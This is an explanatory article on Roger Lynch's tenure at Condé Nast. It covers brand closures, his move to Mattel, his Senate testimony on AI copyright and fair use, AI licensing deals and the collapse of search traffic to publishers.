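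The largest round of closures came on April 16, 2026. Condé Nast shut *Self*, a health and wellness site, and announced that it would stop publishing *Wired* in Italy and wind down *Glamour*'s publishing operations in Germany, Spain and Mexico. *Glamour* would concentrate on the United States and Britain. Lynch told staff that the operations being closed together made up a little over 1% of revenue and were unprofitable, according to MediaPost's *Conde Nast Shrinks*. He wrote that keeping them going limited what the company could invest elsewhere. He also announced changes to the technology teams.

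At a Semafor conference that day, Lynch was asked about the closures. "For us, it's really more about focus," he said. He wanted his teams working on brands with a clear path to growth, and he did not expect to close any more in 2026.

Status, a newsletter about the media industry, reported that the company had laid off 16 union members and that some employees felt "blindsided" because they had just heard how well the business was doing. Samantha Barry, the editor-in-chief of *Glamour*, also left. A former employee told the newsletter that Lynch seemed to think Condé Nast could "cut their way to profitability", and that this might work briefly but was not a long-term plan. Another said that management did not care about investing in smaller brands.

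Lynch's figures are a partial answer to this. He reported growth in both profit and revenue, and cutting costs can't by itself increase revenue. The operations he closed were also too small to have affected the company's profit much. But the former employees were describing a pattern that went back to 2023, and Lynch more or less agreed with them about the smaller brands. They disagreed about whether those brands had a future. According to Status, *Self* and *Glamour* had been losing readers and advertisers to influencers, who could cover health and beauty faster than a magazine could. More investment might have helped, but by 2026 it would have been risky, and Lynch had decided to put the money into *Vogue* and *The New Yorker* instead.

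### The move to Mattel

Lynch had sat on Mattel's board since August 13, 2018, when he was still running Pandora (Mattel (2018)). On September 30, 2026, Mattel named him its next chairman and chief executive. Condé Nast appointed Mike Perlis, a member of its board, interim chief executive.

Lynch and Perlis were due to speak to staff together on October 12. Korach (2026), in *Condé's Toy Story*, said the leadership team beneath them had "dramatically thinned out" under Lynch. Lynch had made a point of replacing nearly all the senior executives, and now several posts needed filling at the same time as his own.

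Advertising also looked weaker than it had in the spring. Lynch had told TBPN in May that the first quarter had beaten its budget and the second looked strong, helped by public interest in the film *The Devil Wears Prada 2*. At the end of October the trade magazine Adweek reported that US advertising would miss its targets for the second half of the year by more than $40m. Adweek, citing internal documents and a person familiar with the finances, put fourth-quarter US advertising at about $130m, more than a fifth below the company's goal (Katz, 2026, *Condé Nast Disputes Reported $40 Million Ad Shortfall Amid Leadership Shakeup*).

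Condé Nast replied that the forecasts were out of date and that revenue was on target. Even if Adweek was right, the company could have missed its target without earning less than the year before. But $130m in one quarter, from one country, is a large sum for a company with annual revenue below $2 billion. Condé Nast still relied heavily on advertisers after seven years of building up subscriptions and events.

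Mattel's shares had risen only 5% in the eight years Ynon Kreiz ran it, while the S&P 500 index of large American companies had gained nearly 200%, Kanatt reported. Tariffs were raising its costs, and one investor, Southeastern Asset Management, had urged it to consider selling itself or merging with its rival Hasbro. Lynch had little direct experience of the toy industry beyond his years on the board, but Mattel, like Condé Nast, owned famous brands and wanted to earn more from them.

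Lynch became Mattel's chairman on October 2 and was to become chief executive "on or before Nov. 2", according to *Mattel Appoints Roger Lynch as Chairman, Chief Executive Officer* (Battle, 2026). Mattel (2026) was already using both titles for him on October 19, so he probably took over well before the deadline. That day, the company named Peter Griffith, formerly of the drug company Amgen, to replace Paul Ruh as finance chief. On November 6, Mattel (2026) announced that Steve Totzke, who had worked there for 30 years, would become president and chief operating officer, and that Roberto Stanichi, the president in charge of marketing and brands, was leaving.

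## How Lynch became a voice on generative AI

At the start of 2023, a few weeks after OpenAI released ChatGPT, Condé Nast set out its principles on AI for its staff. Lynch told The Hollywood Reporter that the main concern was protecting intellectual property. Generative AI software produces text, images or other material after training on large collections of existing works, and Condé Nast believed its magazines were among those works.

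The Associated Press and the German group Axel Springer signed agreements with OpenAI, while The New York Times sued OpenAI and its investor Microsoft on December 27, 2023, according to Time. Lynch had neither signed an agreement nor sued when he appeared before a Senate subcommittee two weeks later. He told The Hollywood Reporter in February that he would much prefer to agree licences, but "if we don't, we will go the route of the Times".

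### The case Lynch put to the Senate

Lynch was one of four witnesses who spoke at the hearing on January 10, 2024, according to the Senate Judiciary Committee's *Oversight of A.I* (2024). The others were Danielle Coffey of the News/Media Alliance, Curtis LeGeyt of the National Association of Broadcasters and Jeff Jarvis, a journalism professor.

Lynch drew on his own career to argue for licensing. In a statement that InPublishing printed as *Roger Lynch testifies*, he said that his earlier businesses had all been built on licences and that the profits had paid for more films, programmes and songs. That is true of Sling TV and Pandora. Chello mainly sold internet access, but Lynch later told TBPN that it made a deal in 1999 to stream live American football.

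Lynch said AI companies had built their tools with "stolen goods". He wanted them to pay both when they trained a model on existing works and when the model responded to a user.

Lynch rejected the argument that an AI model learns from an article much as a person does. He told senators that AI tools kept "complete copies" of the works they trained on. That was an overstatement, because a language model stores numbers adjusted during training rather than the documents themselves, though it can reproduce some passages word for word. In his written answers to Josh Hawley, the subcommittee's senior Republican, in *Questions for the Record*, Lynch dropped the word "complete" and acknowledged that models "encode in new and unique ways".

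Hawley also asked about OpenAI's claim that word-for-word copying was a "rare bug". Lynch replied that Condé Nast had many examples from several of its brands, but he didn't include any. The New York Times had included examples of its own in its lawsuit, including several paragraphs of a 2012 restaurant review that ChatGPT had reproduced.

The output of AI systems was the more direct threat to Condé Nast's business, especially with retrieval-augmented generation (RAG). A RAG system looks up documents and writes its answer from them, so it can use an article published that morning, long after the model's training ended. An ordinary search result shows a snippet and a link, but a full answer may leave the user with no reason to click. Without that visit, the publisher can't show an ad or sell a subscription.

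Lynch said lawsuits would take too long to fix this. More than 20 were pending, and he expected many media companies to go out of business before the Supreme Court settled the matter. He therefore asked Congress to declare that commercial generative AI needs a licence to use copyrighted work.

The other industry witnesses were less sure they needed a new law. LeGeyt called talk of legislation "premature". Coffey saw room for Congress to act but thought existing law gave adequate protection, according to Akin Gump's *Summary of Senate Judiciary Subcommittee on Privacy, Technology, and the Law Hearing* (2024).

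### Whether copying for AI is fair use

Fair use is the US copyright doctrine that allows some uses of a work without permission. Judges weigh four factors: the purpose of the use, the nature of the work, how much of it the user took, and the effect on the market for the original.

Lynch told senators the law was "clear" that a use which harms the market is not fair. But market harm is only one of four factors, and a judge can find a use fair despite some harm if the others favour it. OpenAI relied largely on the purpose of the use. As Tobitt (2024) explained in *While New York Times litigates over AI, many media companies will liquidate*, the company argued that its use was "transformative", meaning that it added something new and did not substitute for the original. That argument is easier to make about training than about a RAG answer that a reader uses in place of the article.

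Hawley was sympathetic to Lynch. He said fair use would be "the exception that swallows the rule" if the AI companies' reading of it prevailed, according to Complete Music Update's *US Congress told to clarify AI training is not fair use* (2024).

Court rulings since then have partly favored each side. In *Bartz v. Anthropic* (June 2025), Judge William Alsup held that training a model on books was fair use but that building a permanent library of pirated copies was not. Anthropic later agreed to settle the case for $1.5 billion. Two days after Alsup's ruling, in *Kadrey v. Meta*, Judge Vince Chhabria ruled for Meta, mainly because the authors had offered too little evidence of harm. Chhabria called market harm the most important fair-use factor and thought that training without permission would be illegal in many cases, which is close to Lynch's view. Neither ruling bound other courts or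 dealt with RAG.

The Congress that heard Lynch ended in January 2025 without making the change he wanted. That July, Hawley and Richard Blumenthal, who had chaired the hearing, introduced a bill that would let people sue AI companies for training on their copyrighted work without consent.

### Opting out and bargaining with Google

AI companies pointed out that publishers could opt out. Lynch said that was too late because the models had already been trained on publishers' work, and opt-outs would now only stop new competitors from catching up. He also said that publishers could not keep their work out of AI answers on Google or Microsoft's Bing without leaving their search results altogether. He told the hearing that most digital publishers got half or more of their traffic from search engines.

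Tobitt disputed this, noting that Google and Bing had both explained how publishers could opt out and stay in search results. The disagreement is partly about whether they meant AI training or AI search. In his written answers, Lynch said Condé Nast already blocked Google's AI training bot on all its sites. But it let Google's search bot past its paywalls so that people could find its articles, and Google's AI search combined search results with generated text. Lynch said users might therefore see paywalled material in an AI answer despite the block on the training bot.

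Hawley asked whether this dependence gave technology companies an unfair advantage in negotiations. Lynch said it was very hard to bargain with companies that could change a publisher's traffic at will, and that Condé Nast always worried about retaliation. Condé Nast also used Google's online advertising exchange, which was the largest.

This was a problem for his own proposal, because a law requiring Google to get a licence would not stop the company from offering a low price to a publisher that needed its traffic.

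### Music as the model

Lynch said that once Congress had acted, "the free market will take care of the rest", as it had in music, film, television and sports. AI companies had argued that getting permission from so many owners was impractical. Lynch pointed to songwriters' societies such as ASCAP and BMI, which already license music in bulk.

The music societies answer the argument about practicality, but they are a poor example of a free market because a federal court can set what ASCAP and BMI charge. Pandora's radio service could also use a statutory licence for recordings. Lynch told TBPN in 2026 that "compulsory rights" had allowed Pandora to stream so much music.

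Lynch had better examples in Pandora's direct licences and Sling TV's carriage agreements, which the companies had to negotiate themselves. He also mentioned the photo agencies Getty Images and Shutterstock, which license pictures from many photographers without a public body setting the price.

Lynch's other example, Australia, also depended on government pressure. He said a law that made large platforms pay for news had brought in $140m a year and led publishers to hire journalists. Jarvis pointed to Canada, where Google agreed to pay about $75m under a similar law, but Meta removed news links instead. Jarvis (2024) said in *Testimony of Jeff Jarvis before the Senate Judiciary Subcommittee* that publishers lost up to a third of their traffic, while Facebook lost none.

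The music business shows that technology companies will license content when the law clearly requires it. Lynch made this narrower point in his written answers, and it is more convincing than his appeal to the free market.

### Jeff Jarvis and the right to learn

Jarvis taught at the City University of New York and had once run the online arm of Advance, the company that owns Condé Nast. He asked whether AI should have the same right people have to read, learn and use what they know. He said journalists constantly take facts from one another's work and could not do their jobs otherwise.

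He thought publishers had long treated new media as thieves. Early American newspapers exchanged copies by post for free and reprinted each other's articles, and copyright law did not cover newspapers until 1909. In 1933, publishers pressed radio broadcasters into an agreement that limited them to two news updates a day.

Jarvis also worried about what would happen if publishers won. If reliable journalism were available only to people and companies that could pay, everyone else, including AI models, would be left with propaganda. Large technology companies could afford licences, but small firms and open-source developers might not be able to. He opposed a compulsory licence for training data and wanted a broader reading of fair use.

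Jarvis was right that copyright does not protect facts. His concern about small developers is also hard to dismiss. Lynch had complained that opt-outs protected established AI companies from new competitors, but a licensing requirement could do the same.

Jarvis said much less about AI answers that replace an article. A reporter who learns something from a rival's story still has to write their own, while an AI system can give the substance of the original to anyone who asks. Jarvis hoped AI would push journalists to see their work as a service to communities instead of "content", but that does not explain who would pay for the long investigations Lynch had in mind.

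### Licences and a lawsuit

In August 2024, Lynch (2024) told staff in a memo that Condé Nast had made a multi-year agreement with OpenAI. The agreement let OpenAI show material from *Vogue*, *The New Yorker* and other titles in ChatGPT and in a search product it was testing, according to TheWrap's *Condé Nast Partners With OpenAI to Let ChatGPT Surface Work*. The Week's *OpenAI, Condé Nast and the future of the media* described it as a deal to train chatbots, but the OpenAI statement it quoted was about giving answers with clear sources. Lynch's memo did not mention training or a price.

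Lynch presented the agreement as a continuation of "what we started in Washington", but it also undercut part of what he had said there. In January he had told senators that AI companies expected to use journalism for free and that Congress had to step in. Seven months later, one of the largest AI companies had agreed to pay without any change in the law. The threat of lawsuits may have helped, and a publisher with less famous magazines might not have got the same offer.

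Condé Nast's union was unhappy about how little Lynch had told employees. The NewsGuild of New York (2024) called his message "a vague email" and demanded a meeting where staff could ask questions. Lynch had argued that licence fees would pay for more journalism, and he told staff that the OpenAI money would help do that, but they had no way to check without knowing the deal's price.

Condé Nast also went to court, as the Times had. In February 2025, it joined *The Atlantic*, *Forbes*, *The Guardian* and other publishers in suing Cohere, a Canadian AI company, in New York. They accused Cohere of copying their articles for training and for retrieval-augmented generation (RAG), and of attributing invented articles to their publications. Lynch had made much the same complaints to the Senate. That November, Judge Colleen McMahon refused to dismiss the claims that Cohere had challenged, including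 one about AI summaries that could replace the articles.

Condé Nast also licensed its content to Amazon but had no agreement with Google in the first half of 2026, according to Everything-PR's *The Condé Nast Doctrine*. In 2024, Lynch had worried more about Google's power over traffic than about any other company's.

Before leaving for Mattel, Lynch told a company meeting about another multi-year licence, this one with Meta. Davies (2026) reported the deal in *Condé Nast strikes AI licensing deal with Meta*, citing two people familiar with the matter, but gave no price. News Corp's three-year deal with Meta was worth up to $50m a year, but News Corp publishes daily newspapers, so that figure is only a loose guide to what Condé Nast's deal was worth. David Buttle, a consultant to publishers, told Davies that Condé Nast's product and lifestyle journalism could help Meta's shopping features.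 If so, Meta may have been paying more for shopping advice than for the war reporting and investigations that Lynch had described to senators.

### Planning for no search traffic

By 2026 Lynch was talking less about changing the law and more about doing without traffic from Google. Google's share of visits to Condé Nast's websites had fallen from a majority a few years earlier to about 25% in 2025, according to PPC Land's *Conde Nast CEO calls Google AI a death blow*. In February he told the Financial Times that Google's AI summaries were "another sort of death blow". He expected search to stop being a meaningful source of traffic within a couple of years, according to MediaPost's *AI Becomes 'Death Blow' To Google Search, Conde Nast CEO Says*.

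Lynch told TBPN in May that Condé Nast had budgeted for a fall in search traffic three years in a row, and that traffic fell further than forecast each time. So in 2025 he told his teams to plan as if search traffic were zero, though he expected it to settle at a low single-digit share. Brands without a convincing plan became a lower priority.

Other publishers were in a similar position. Nicholas Thompson, chief executive of *The Atlantic*, told staff in 2025 to assume that Google traffic would drop toward zero, according to Simonetti and Blunt. PPC Land reported that Google search's share of referrals to news publishers fell from about 51% in 2023 to about 27% by late 2025.

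Lynch had warned the Senate that AI would take traffic from publishers, and AI did cause some of this decline, though not all of it. He had shown his board an old Google results page beside a new one for the same search. The old page had a few sponsored links and then ten ordinary results. The new one began with an AI summary, followed by rows of shopping links.

ChatGPT did not make up for the lost visits either, as it still accounted for less than 1% of publishers' page views in March 2026, according to PPC Land. The OpenAI agreement could bring in money, but Lynch had also told staff it would "expand the reach" of their work, which looks doubtful if he meant visits to Condé Nast's own sites.

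Condé Nast still reported higher revenue and profit in 2025. Lynch had warned the Senate in 2024 that without licences "the ecosystem will collapse". In 2026 he told TBPN that a flood of poor AI-generated material would benefit publishers that could stand out from it, though weaker ones might not survive. OpenAI, which was paying Condé Nast for its content, had bought TBPN the month before, according to Search Engine Journal. Lynch's two views are compatible, because he had spoken to the Senate for the whole industry and was now speaking for one of its stronger companies, which could gain readers if others closed.

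### AI for software, people for magazines

In 2024, Hawley asked whether AI could replace any of Condé Nast's employees. Lynch answered, "We have no such plans," but added that new technology might require different skills.

Lynch's answer to Hawley may well have been true when he gave it, but two years later he had such plans. A new head of product and technology started in December 2025, and Lynch told him to rethink everything from scratch. After pilots lasting six to eight weeks, Condé Nast reorganised its technology teams in April 2026. Lynch told TBPN that projects that had needed 10 or 12 people now needed three or four and moved three times as fast, because AI wrote and tested the software. Whole departments were no longer necessary, and he expected fewer entry-level jobs for software engineers.

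Lynch was firmer about AI in the magazines. In 2024 he told Hawley that Condé Nast did not allow articles generated solely by AI, except to report on or make a point about the technology. In 2026 he promised that the company would always have "human created content". He said readers wanted it and that Condé Nast had no advantage in producing anything else. Neither statement rules out using AI to help with an article.

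Lynch's favourite evidence was an advertisement by the clothing company Guess that used an AI-generated model. It ran in *Vogue*'s August 2025 issue, according to McCarthy's *Guess ad in Vogue magazine sparks controversy with its models* (2025). PPC Land dated it to June 2024, probably because Lynch said "last June" in the interview. A different AI-generated model had appeared in *Vogue Portugal* that month, according to Dawn's *An AI model in Vogue?* (2025).

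Some readers cancelled their subscriptions over the Guess advertisement, according to the OECD's *Vogue Faces Backlash Over Use of AI-Generated Models in August 2025 Issue* (2025). Lynch said people were angrier with *Vogue* than with Guess, and that he "loved it" because it showed that they expected the magazine to be real. The reaction suggests that some readers care a great deal, though it doesn't show how many. *Vogue* had still accepted the advertisement, so the promise of human-made content evidently did not cover advertising.

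Lynch does not appear to have spoken publicly about AI since taking over at Mattel. In June 2025, while he was a director, the toymaker announced an agreement with OpenAI to develop AI-powered products and give its staff OpenAI's tools. Mattel said it was not licensing its characters to OpenAI. Lynch's part in the board's discussions is not public.
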